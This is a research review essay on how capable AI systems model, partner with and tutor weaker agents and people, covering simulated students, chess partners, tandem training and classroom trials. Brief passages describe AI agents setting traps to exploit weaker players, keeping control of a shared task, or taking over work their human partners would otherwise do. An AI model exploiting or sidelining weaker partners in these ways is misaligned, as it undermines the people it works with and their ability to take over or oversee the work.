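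In most of the violations, the model knew or learned more than its character should have. It gave away knowledge or methods in 67% of Raphael's violations, 55% of Caleb's and 37% of Cecilia's. It noticed a mistake it should have missed, or learned something it shouldn't have, in 8 to 12%. Because some replies may have done both, the total for this leakage is a range, between 54% and 65% of all violations, though it was less than half of Cecilia's. The model also made errors in the other direction. When asked to take 70 from 120, Raphael once said he didn't know, when he should have confidently answered 150.

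Xu and colleagues then took cases of leakage from Raphael's and Caleb's conversations and put the same questions to five model configurations, three times each. They asked each question in four ways. The results for GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original failures, were as follows:

| How the model received the question | Raphael: failed again | Caleb: failed again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
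| With the earlier conversation included in its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| After a replay of the earlier conversation, turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new version of the conversation, using the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that a conversation creates competing demands, because the model has to maintain a misconception while responding to a teacher who is trying to make progress. More capable models generally failed less often, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 failed slightly less often than it did without reasoning when the question was asked on its own, but more often in the conversational versions.

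Xu and colleagues included only conversations with at least one violation, so their rate of 15% (488 violations in 3,339 replies) overstates how often these simulated pupils go wrong. The replays also began from moments when GPT-5.3-chat had already failed in conversation. Replaying the conversation recreates the circumstances of the failure, while asking the question alone removes them, so the gap between the two might be smaller for questions picked at random. This selection may also make GPT-5.5 look better in comparison with GPT-5.3-chat, since the replayed failures were all GPT-5.3-chat's. It wouldn't explain differences among the other models.

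Small differences in these results could easily be noise, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 20 cases for Raphael and 17 for Caleb. Four AI models judged the replies. People reviewed about 200 of the replies on which at least three of the models had agreed, and reached the same verdict 81% of the time.

### Thinking aloud

A simulated student's reasoning can also be too orderly. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used recordings of ten university students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 what a student had just said, told it to act as a novice, and asked for the student's next thought. When one student had said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 continued with a step-by-step reconstruction of the whole problem and its solution.

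The model's remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. When Borchers and colleagues also gave the model the problem, the student's earlier answers and the tutor's feedback, its remarks became slightly closer in meaning to the students', but even more unnaturally coherent.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average estimate of their chance of success was 69% when it had little context and 83% when it had more. Even with more context, it predicted which steps a student would get right only slightly better than chance. A helper that overestimated students in this way would give explanations that were too advanced or stop explaining too soon.

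These results come from only ten students, and the very short instructions didn't describe any student's particular gaps. They also don't show that the error grows with capability, since WizardLM-2-7B, a much smaller model, overestimated the students even more. Borchers and colleagues suggest that both models learned from textbook-like solutions, which leave out hesitations and wrong turns.

### Training on a student's own record

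If a model's training lacks the right examples, one remedy is to add them. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of about four billion parameters on the records of many students in a subject, then trained a separate copy on the record of each of 60 further students. They compared these copies with GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which received a profile of each student and instructions to respond as that student would.

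| What counts as a match (1 is best) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess: the move the player actually made | 0.216 | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| English essays: a similar rate and mix of errors | 0.472 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Maths: the answer the student actually chose | 0.512 | 0.612 | 0.638 |

In chess, the trained model was more than twice as accurate as GPT-5.4. Maia2, a chess program that imitates human players of a given strength, scored 0.454. In maths, the trained model was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, although training had raised its score considerably from 0.492.

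This test penalizes a simulator for being too weak as well as too strong, so the scores don't show directly whether training reduced leakage. Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator corrected its mistake after guidance from a tutor, and StudentSim again did best, scoring 0.91 in chess compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.4. But they counted correct answers, regardless of what the real student would have done next. A simulator that took every hint would get a perfect score, while an accurate simulation of Raphael, who goes back to his own method after every lesson, would score very badly.

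Yang and colleagues also used a simulator trained on many chess players to train an AI tutor. Competitive players found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of this tutor's replies, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. The difference can't all be attributed to the better simulated student, because the first tutor's training also penalised it for misdescribing the board.

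### Predicting what people choose

A helper often needs only to predict what a weaker agent will do, without imitating it. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models from 2024 predict people's decisions, using nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble has the higher expected value (0.6 × $10 = $6), but many people would take the $5.

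When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. In the choice model with the parameter β, its predictions corresponded to a β far too high for people. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to people's actual choices.

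Stronger models predicted more rational choices, but they also predicted people's actual choices better. From the small Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o, the correlation between predictions and expected value rose from 0.57 to 0.94, and the correlation between predictions and people's choices rose from 0.46 to 0.61.

People also expect each other to be more rational than they are. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o infer someone's preferences from her choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. A model can therefore agree closely with human judgements about other people and still be wrong about what people do.

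Later studies found that more capable models don't always simulate people better. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way groups of people had answered questions from 20 surveys and experiments. A score of 100 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than assuming that every answer was equally popular. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Larger models in the same family generally did better, but extra reasoning didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 with it. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that even size didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1-Nano simulated computer users better than the larger GPT-4.1, and extended reasoning in GPT-5 made no difference.

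Other experiments test what models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), models built for reasoning nearly always picked the gamble with the higher expected value, and resembled people less than ordinary chat models did. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that 12 models, including GPT-5.4, all bought the fancier product more often when the situation suggested a treat, as people do. The leading theory is that people in these situations become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, but the models showed both changes in only 26% of cases. These results are weaker evidence about understanding, because a model may be able to predict choices it would not make itself.

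Models predict human choices much better when trained on records of them. Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training an existing language model on people's decisions in psychology experiments, and Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2025) combined machine learning with a psychological theory of how people choose between gambles. Both approaches predict people well. Liu and colleagues note that fairly simple machine-learning models can capture the choices that GPT-4o mispredicted, so those choices were predictable and GPT-4o's model of the people making them was wrong.

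*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) warns against treating such predictions as explanations. A model can learn that people often refuse a gamble but not identify whether they fear losses, misjudge the odds or aren't paying attention. So the engineer could predict the villagers' choices correctly and still mistake their errors for aims.

### A product of training, or something that lasts?

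Models may misrepresent weaker minds because companies train them to be correct and helpful. A company usually begins with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and then trains it further to give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models from before and after this second stage. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Both models in a pair learned from the same original text, so the further-trained model's worse predictions are hard to explain by its knowing too much.

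However, the second stage of training improved predictions of one-off games and of choices between gambles. Shapira and colleagues think it shifts a model's expectations towards what people ought to do, which improves predictions where people mostly do it and worsens them where people retaliate or hold grudges. Hu and colleagues similarly found that this kind of training helped on questions where people largely agree and hurt where they differ. Since the second stage improved predictions about gambles, it probably isn't the main cause of the error Liu and colleagues found with them. Training in mathematics is a better candidate, since Ge and colleagues found that versions of a model trained for mathematical reasoning chose much more as if they were calculating expected value than ordinary versions did.

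The success of Centaur and StudentSim also suggests that training causes the error, because different training data reduced it. The most capable models generally leaked least in the replays, whereas they should have leaked most if knowing more made it harder for a model to represent a pupil.

The other possibility is that any mind has lasting difficulty reasoning as if it knew less than it does. Human experts overlook beginners' misconceptions and overestimate what beginners know, even though experts haven't been trained to be helpful the way models are. Borchers and colleagues call this the expert blind spot. The results on reasoning effort also fit this explanation, because a model that thinks longer before it answers as Raphael has more chances to work out the right answer, which it then has to suppress. GPT-5.3-chat leaked even though its instructions spelled out Raphael's rule, which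 also seems significant.

StudentSim is limited evidence against this possibility, because its small model couldn't reliably produce legal chess moves before training and so had little knowledge of chess to hold back. Centaur isn't conclusive either, because predicting a choice doesn't require staying in character through a long conversation.

The evidence favours training as the cause for short predictions, but is less clear for long imitations. A good test would train a very capable model on conversations with real pupils, confirm that it can still subtract when it isn't playing a part, and count how often its own ability shows over a long lesson. Until someone does this, an engineer that wants to know how villagers will read a plan would probably do better to collect examples of villagers reading plans than to spend longer imagining it.

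## Acting so that a weaker partner can carry on

An engineer that knows how villagers read plans can choose a plan for a bridge that they can finish without the engineer. It might choose a different plan if it were building the bridge alone, because an agent's strongest action is sometimes one that a weaker partner can't follow up.

Suppose a strong chess player and a weak one play as a team, and a coin toss decides which of them makes each move. The strong player's best move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if she also makes the next one. Her partner finds the right follow-up only 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the team with a 40% chance, so if the coin picks him, the team's chance is 52% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%). Before the toss for the next move, the team's chance is therefore 66%.

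She could instead play a plainer move that gives the team a 70% chance of winning if she makes the next move and 67.5% if her partner does. The team can then expect to win 68.75% of the time. She should play it, even though it's ten percentage points worse if she makes the next move herself.

Her best move would again be the right choice if she had more than about a 61% chance of making the next move, or if her partner found the follow-up more than about 44% of the time. So she might do better to teach him the follow-up than to keep playing plainer moves.

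### Chess with a weak partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built chess programs to make moves that a less skilled partner could follow up well. They call this *skill-compatibility*, which is different from the strength of the moves themselves. Their standard strong player was Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself and that they estimate at a superhuman rating of about 3050. The weak player was Maia, which imitates human moves. They mostly used a version trained on the games of people rated 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile.

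They used two formats, each with two teams of one strong and one weak player. In "stochastic tag team", a coin toss before each move decides which teammate makes it, and the teammates can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses which one to move and where. People also play hand and brain for fun, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said he often picks weaker moves in it because they suit his partner better.

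Hamade and colleagues tried three ways of making a better strong partner:

- The tree-search agent searches ahead using only Maia's predictions and Maia's judgement of positions, so it expects everyone to play like Maia.
- The look-ahead agent has a model of every player in the game. In tag team, it simulates the next two turns after each of its most promising moves.
- The trained agent starts as a copy of Leela and learns from 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

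Two coin tosses can come out in four ways, since either member of the opposing team may move next, followed by either member of the agent's own team. The look-ahead agent chooses the move m with the highest average chance of winning:

average for m = ¼ × Σ (chance of winning after m, given who makes the next two moves)

This calculation extends the one in the coin-toss example to include the opponents' turn. In hand and brain, the agent instead averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.

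Each agent then replaced Leela as Maia's partner and played against a team of Leela and Maia. The table gives the share of points won, with a draw counting as half a win, so 50% means the teams were equal.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Trained | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
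| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The tree-search agent almost never beats Leela in ordinary chess, yet it's a better partner than Leela in both formats. Being weak and similar to the partner isn't enough to explain this, because a second Maia was a terrible partner.

### Helping and setting traps

To see where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced its team's chance of winning. In tag team, the look-ahead agent's own moves lowered that chance by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for the opposing Leela. But its weak partner's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points on average, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The two weak partners were the same program, so the look-ahead agent lost a little through its own moves and gained more through its effect on the weak partners' moves.

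Some of that effect came from helping its partner, and some from leading the other team's weak player into mistakes. A version that only helped scored 57.0%, and one that only set traps scored 62.5%. A bridge project has no opposing team, so 57.0% is a better guide to what the villagers could gain from an engineer with this skill. The result for traps is also a reason for caution, because an agent can use the same model of a weaker mind to help or exploit it.

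In hand and brain, the tree-search agent's choice of piece led Maia to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen freely. The agent gained partly by creating difficult positions for the opponents. They lost 4.8 points on their next move after the agent overruled its partner, compared with 3.8 after Leela overruled its partner. Some guidance was still better than none, since Maia scored only 40% against the team of Leela and Maia when it played without a strong partner.

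### When the partner is someone else

The look-ahead agent's score depends on how accurately it models its partner. Hamade and colleagues trained versions of Maia to imitate two people. With an exact model of its partner, the agent scored 68% and 66.5%, compared with 57% and 53% with a general model of players at about that level. Across models of 23 individual players, the median score with a general model was 53.3%. The agent was clearly ahead with 18 of them, and the other five results were inconclusive.

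The look-ahead agent designed for Maia did worse with a partner of the same strength but a different style. A partner's strength doesn't show which mistakes it will make. A weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, plays about as well as the 1100-rated Maia but chooses quite different moves. The agent scored 44% with this partner, so the team would have been better off with Leela.

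Underestimating a partner seemed riskier than overestimating it. All the agents designed for a 1900-rated Maia beat Leela's team when paired with the 1100-rated one, scoring from 51% to 57%. Of the six designed for the 1100-rated Maia, three lost when paired with the 1900-rated one. Hamade and colleagues suspect that these agents weakened their own moves to set traps that better players avoid. If so, underestimating a partner would be less risky for a helper that has no opponents.

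No people played in these experiments. Maia imitates human moves, but it doesn't learn during a match or lose patience with its partner. The partners couldn't talk, so the strong agent could never explain its plan.

### Handing over in mid-sentence

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models. A strong model and a weak one wrote each answer together, with a coin toss at each new word to determine which of them continued. Only the strong model was trained, and its training reinforced correct answers. They define a partial solution as intelligible to an agent if the agent can continue it without ruining it.

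The strong model was a version of Llama 2 trained on school maths problems, where it had learned to repeat each calculation in double angle brackets. The weak model didn't use this notation. After 20 rounds of training together, the share of the strong model's answers with the notation fell from 99% to 0%. When the weak model wrote in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the strong model also switched from English to that language, and it made both changes without being told to.

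The strong model's accuracy when working alone also fell, from 39% to 33%, though it stayed above the weak model's 24%. But when West and colleagues trained the strong model on answers it had written by itself, its accuracy fell by about as much, and it kept the notation. This drop therefore probably came from their simple training method rather than from the partner.

A better training method seems to avoid this cost. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, and trained one of them on competition maths while the other stayed as it was. They compared this with ordinary training, in which the model writes every answer alone. Both methods produced models that were about equally good by themselves. When the trained model had to alternate with the untrained one after each step of reasoning,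 the model from ordinary training kept 94.3% of its solo score, and the model from joint training kept 99.8%. (The score is the chance of getting at least one right answer in four attempts.)

They switched writers between words rather than between sentences because a strong model could otherwise learn to keep control by never finishing a sentence. Similarly, an engineer might keep control of a project by designing a bridge with no stage at which the villagers can take over.

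Jiao and colleagues point out that a successful handover doesn't prove that the weak model understood anything. The weak model may have solved part of the problem independently, or the strong model may have corrected its mistakes. The gap between the partners was also small, since it was only what one of them had learned in this training.

A strong agent can also adapt its instructions instead of its own behaviour. *Skill Transfer* (2026) concerns written procedures that AI agents save and share. Strong and weak agents often carry out the same procedure very differently, and a procedure that helps one agent can harm another. Its method compares the two agents' steps, finds where the weak one goes wrong, and revises the procedure until it works better for that agent. This closed much of the gap on several benchmarks without any change to the weak agent. Similarly, an engineer could watch the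 villagers try to follow its repair manual and then rewrite the pages where they went wrong.

### Cooking and building with people

Researchers have often tested AI partners with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. Carroll and colleagues introduced this version in 2019 and found that agents trained with copies of themselves worked well with those copies. When paired with a model of human play, however, these agents did much worse than agents trained with such a model. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly.

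Recording enough human play for this kind of training is expensive. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, instead trained an agent with 16 artificial partners of varying skill and style. Training rewarded the agent for learning a small set of routines that were distinct from each other and stayed recognisable with different partners. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the players get in each other's way unless they go round in the same direction. The agent learned to match the direction the person chose.

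Nineteen people played with this agent and with an earlier one, for 20 minutes each. In the most cramped kitchen, the average score was 118 points with the new agent and 80 with the old one, a difference of about two soups. The new agent did better in all five kitchens, by between 30% and 75% according to the reported averages. (Ahmad and colleagues themselves give the range as 22–47%, which doesn't match those averages.)

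A team's score can rise even when the person contributes less. In four of the five kitchens, Ahmad and colleagues penalised the agent during training whenever its partner served a soup. This encourages the players to specialise, but it also gives the agent a reason to serve the soups itself. The scores don't measure how much of the cooking the people did, or how well they would have managed if the agent had left halfway through.

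The assistant in *AssistanceZero* has a harder job, because it helps a person construct a building in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and likely goal, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its own actions. In a test, participants needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is good if the person just wants the building, but villagers who want to be able to mend their own bridge may prefer to do more of the work.

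### Finding out what a partner can do

To leave a partner work that the partner can finish, an agent has to know what the partner is able to do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot whose human partner leaves it to carry a bulky object. The person may be unable to lift the object, or may have decided to do something else.

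Their method describes the partner by a list of abilities, each either present or absent. After a task, the agent tries many possible lists, simulates how two partners with those abilities would have done the task together, and favours the lists whose simulations best match what happened. It then plans the next task using its best estimate of the partner's abilities. Because the estimate describes the person rather than the task, it can be useful for quite different jobs later.

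A small example shows how quickly such evidence can build up. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a villager can't lift a beam. If she can lift it, she'll still leave it to the engineer half the time. If she can't, she'll always leave it. After she has left three beams in a row, the chance that she can't lift them is 67%:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.67

But if she has agreed with the other villagers that lifting is the engineer's job, she would leave every beam anyway, and the engineer can learn nothing from the three beams. Tisnikar and colleagues found a similar problem when they recorded 225 attempts at Overcooked by 15 people. People often didn't follow the plan that the agent considered best, so comparing them with that plan alone gave poor estimates. Comparing them with a range of reasonable plans worked substantially better.

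This method gives the agent the goal and has it infer the partner's abilities, whereas most inverse planning methods assume the abilities and infer the goal. If both are unknown, an engineer that sees someone avoid the river may be unable to tell whether she can't swim or doesn't want to cross. Tisnikar and colleagues also analysed the human recordings afterwards, so that analysis doesn't show whether people do better with a partner that has estimated their abilities.

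### Advice from a stronger critic

A strong agent can also leave all the work to its partner and give feedback on it. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026), one model solved a problem and another marked each step as correct, partly correct or wrong. The solver then used the criticism to try again, for up to four rounds.

Much stronger critics seemed to help a lot. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, is listed as solving 11.7% of 30 competition maths problems alone. With advice from Gemma 4, which solved 89.2% alone, it reached 70.0%. Critics only slightly stronger than the solver sometimes did harm. Nemotron-3-Super solved 90.2% of the problems alone, but never more than 80.0% with advice from GLM-5.1, which solved 92.7%.

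Advice lowered the solver's score on programming problems by 29 to 64 points in all three pairs for which Chen gives a solo score. The critic was weaker than the solver in two of these pairs and stronger in the third, so the critic's weakness can't fully explain the drop. Chen suggests that programming mistakes often show up only when someone runs the program, which the critic couldn't do.

Chen reports a correlation of 0.90 between the critic's lead over the solver and the solver's improvement, but the published figures for all 11 pairs with a solo score give only about 0.64. The solo scores also look unreliable. One of them is 11.7% of 30 problems, which is three and a half problems, so it can't come from a single run, whereas the scores with a critic apparently do. Another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, improved from 26.7% to 90.0% with a critic, but it also reached 88.9% by answering five times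 and taking the most common answer. A model that gets most problems wrong would rarely gain that much from voting, so 26.7% probably understates its ability.

The more convincing comparison uses the same critics in two ways. When the critics commented on each step, the solvers scored 90.0% in maths, 94.9% in science and 50.0% in programming. When the critics commented only on the final answer, the solvers scored 80.0%, 86.4% and 37.9%. In one example, the critic told a solver only that its answer was wrong, and the solver abandoned a correct method and made a new mistake. When the critic told it that the first four steps were right and the fifth had counted one case twice, it kept the first four and fixed the fifth.

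But that critic also told the solver to subtract 1, which more or less gave it the answer, so the solver's success doesn't show that it would do better on the next problem without help. In the maths test, GPT-OSS-20B with Gemma 4's advice still did worse than Gemma 4 alone, so the advice made sense only if there was some reason for the weaker model to do the work.

### Whether people want a much abler partner

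People may not want to work with the partner that performs best. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants generally liked an AI partner less the more it outperformed them. Partners designed to be considerate contributed as much to the team's performance as partners that focused on their own scores. So a capable agent may be able to make itself easier to work with without hurting the team's performance much, if at all.

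*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) offers some related evidence about human leaders. The study compared the intelligence test scores of 379 middle managers at multinational companies with their colleagues' ratings of their leadership. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and fell beyond that. Simonton had earlier predicted a peak about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above a group's average. On his theory, people find leaders harder to understand when those leaders are much more intelligent than they are.

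This is weak evidence about larger gaps. The study measured how people rated their leaders, not how well the teams performed, and few managers have scores far above the peak. Highly intelligent managers may also differ from the others in ways the study didn't measure. The chess experiments suggest that a capable agent can learn to suit a weaker partner, so the lower ratings may not be an unavoidable result of high intelligence.

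### Partners who change

The weak partners in the chess and tandem experiments stayed the same throughout, but villagers who work with an engineer for a year will change, perhaps by learning to read its plans or by forgetting how to build without it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that because partners change, systems trained as if the world were fixed are unlikely to cooperate well.

Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing AI systems make phantom restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Restaurants that are officially full end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system has done what its designers asked. They call this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in other agents'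 behaviour, the faster those agents change it.

The booking systems are competitors, though, whereas the engineer and the villagers want the same bridge. A partner who shares the aim has a reason to adapt helpfully. The developers that He and colleagues followed, for instance, got more out of AI over many months of using it. But even a helper that shares people's aims may lead them to lose their skills, as in the radiology example, and Trivedi and colleagues point out that a measure of what people and AI achieve together can't detect that loss.

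They also consider the reply that competition will favour cooperative systems because people will abandon the others. They answer that competition has this effect only when partners meet repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish bad behaviour. Much AI use doesn't meet these conditions, because companies can retrain a system or hide who is responsible for it. But a village that works with one engineer for years, and can dismiss it, comes much closer to meeting them.

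The look-ahead agent is a partial counterexample to their argument. It judged positions using Leela, which had never trained with a weak partner, and adding a model of the other players was enough to make the agent a good teammate. But those players never adapted to the agent, and it did badly with a partner whose style its model didn't cover.

A fairer test would compare equally able systems, some trained only on fixed data and others trained with partners who adapt. People would work with the systems for months, and researchers would measure what the people and systems achieved together and what the people could still do alone. If Trivedi and colleagues are right, the systems trained on fixed data should fall further behind as capability increases. If those systems kept up and people kept their skills, this would count heavily against the argument. It wouldn't answer the separate objection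 that the people affected would have had no say.

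## Helping without taking the project over

Suppose the engineer built the footbridge overnight. The children could walk to school in the morning, and few villagers would regret not having helped build it. But if the engineer also wrote the songs for the opening party and appointed the committee to maintain the bridge, many would object, even if the songs were better than theirs and the committee was well chosen.

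### Results, activities and self-government

Someone with a disease wants a cure and doesn't need to take part in finding it. If a stronger agent does all the research, she gets everything she wanted.

Some people take on a project because they want to do the activity itself, and a helper that does the whole job for them ends the project. Someone solving a crossword could wait and copy the answers from the next day's paper if all she wanted was a completed grid. A man learning the piano can already hear better music on recordings than he will ever play.

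People in a self-governing town want good rules, but they also want to make those rules themselves. A much more capable agent might write better parking rules than the council, but if it imposed them, the town would no longer be governing itself.

The crossword solver can let someone else choose the puzzle, but she has to find the answers herself. The town can let someone else do nearly all the work, including the research and the drafting, as long as it makes the decisions. To do that, its council has to read the drafts and understand them well enough to reject a bad one.

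### Chosen obstacles

In *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, the philosopher Bernard Suits (2005) defines playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. The *prelusory goal* is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The *constitutive rules* forbid efficient ways of achieving it, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The *lusory means* are the less efficient ways that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club. The *lusory attitude* is the player's acceptance of the rules because they make the game possible. Suits remarks that people regard needless obstacles as irrational everywhere except in games, where they seem essential (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2026).

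A helper that knew only golf's prelusory goal, getting the ball into the hole, would simply drop it in. To help a golfer, it has to know which obstacles she wants to keep. Then it can carry her clubs or correct her grip. People often don't mention these obstacles. One crossword solver allows herself a dictionary and another doesn't, and neither would think to tell a helper. So a helper that had correctly inferred someone's goal could still ruin her project by taking the shortest route to it.

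Suits also argues that in a utopia where nobody needed anything, games would be the only thing left worth doing. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) describes the philosopher Christopher Yorke's objection that we can't make sense of this ideal because we have no clear idea what utopian games would involve. The objection counts against Suits's utopia more than against his definition of games, which fits the ones people play now. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for years, and people still play chess and learn new ideas from the programs.

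In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left for people to do if they built superintelligence safely and used it well. Human labour would become obsolete, and people would reach a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", in which no practical purpose requires their efforts. This goes further than losing one's job. Someone without a job can still go running to stay healthy, but she would lose that reason for running if tiny machines in her body kept her healthy anyway.

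Bostrom also expects human nature to become entirely malleable. The piano student could then acquire a concert pianist's skill by having his brain altered. He would have to decide whether he wanted the result of being able to play or the activity of learning. He has never had to choose between them because, at present, he can't become able to play without learning.

Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists the "gift of purpose" among the sources of purpose that Bostrom considers. You receive it when a friend needs you personally to do something for her. A machine can't take this task over, because then you wouldn't be the one who did it. It's hard to say how satisfying a life of such tasks would be. People run marathons although cars are faster, but this is weak evidence about a world where nobody depends on anyone, because other people still depend on today's runners for other things.

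### Mixed projects

Most real projects mix the three kinds of aim. The villagers want their children to get across the river, but they also want to mend the bridge themselves and choose where it goes. People are used to deciding which parts of a project to hand over. A keen gardener may hire someone to fell a tree, and most novelists are happy to leave typesetting to a printer. A helper may therefore not need to classify the project, because it can ask the owner which parts she wants to keep.

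This works if the owner knows which parts matter to her. A mathematician might hand over her routine calculations and realise a year later that she used to get her ideas while doing them. People also want different things at different times. A crossword solver who asks for an answer late at night because she wants to go to bed may regret it in the morning.

### Scaffolding

People who are learning to do something usually want to become able to do it without help. In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how tutors give help that leads to this, and called it *scaffolding*. They studied a tutor who helped 30 children, aged three to five, build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible and helped only with the parts that were still too hard, for instance by showing how two blocks fitted together or pointing out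 that a piece was the wrong way round. As a learner improves, the tutor withdraws the help.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested whether AI can help in this way. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. Each exam problem was very similar to a practice problem.

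The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. The second had an ordinary chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had a tutoring version that was told to give hints rather than answers, and teachers supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes. The table adds the effects estimated in the preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, to the average scores of the students without AI.

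| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary assistant | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutoring assistant | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The ordinary assistant raised practice scores by almost half and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores and made no clear difference to exam scores. Its safeguards seem to have prevented the harm, but students who used it learned no more than they would have from their textbooks.

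The students' most common message to the ordinary assistant was "What is the answer?", and its answer to that question was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues think students were harmed mainly by using it as a crutch, not by being misled, because the harm on an exam problem had little to do with how often the assistant made logical errors on the matching practice problem. The students didn't notice the harm. Those with the ordinary assistant didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought it had helped them do better in the exam. So people may be poor judges of which parts of a project they can safely hand over.

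A more recent experiment had a better result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points, though this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). More of the students with AI broke the rules during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate might account for about a fifth of the first gain. Nobody broke them during the second test.

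The two experiments' results may differ because the students used AI for different things. The Turkish students could use it to skip the kind of problem that would be on their exam. The Americans mostly asked for explanations, and spent more of their time reading and less writing. The 9% of AI users who only had it do the work for them got much higher marks on their essays than students without AI, but this advantage had gone a week later when they wrote without it. That was only about six students, so it's weak evidence by itself.

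Other trials also give mixed results. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall effect on an unaided exam among 572 students. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found in experiments with 1,222 people that those who had used AI did worse without it and gave up more readily. But Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered some learners away from simply getting answers from an AI tool. In four of them, including the Turkish one, these learners did better on later tests than other users of the same tool.

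An AI tutor can also adapt to the learner, as a human tutor does. Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI* describes a follow-up experiment in which all the students had the same AI tutor, but some received practice problems in an order chosen for each student. Those students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam than the rest.

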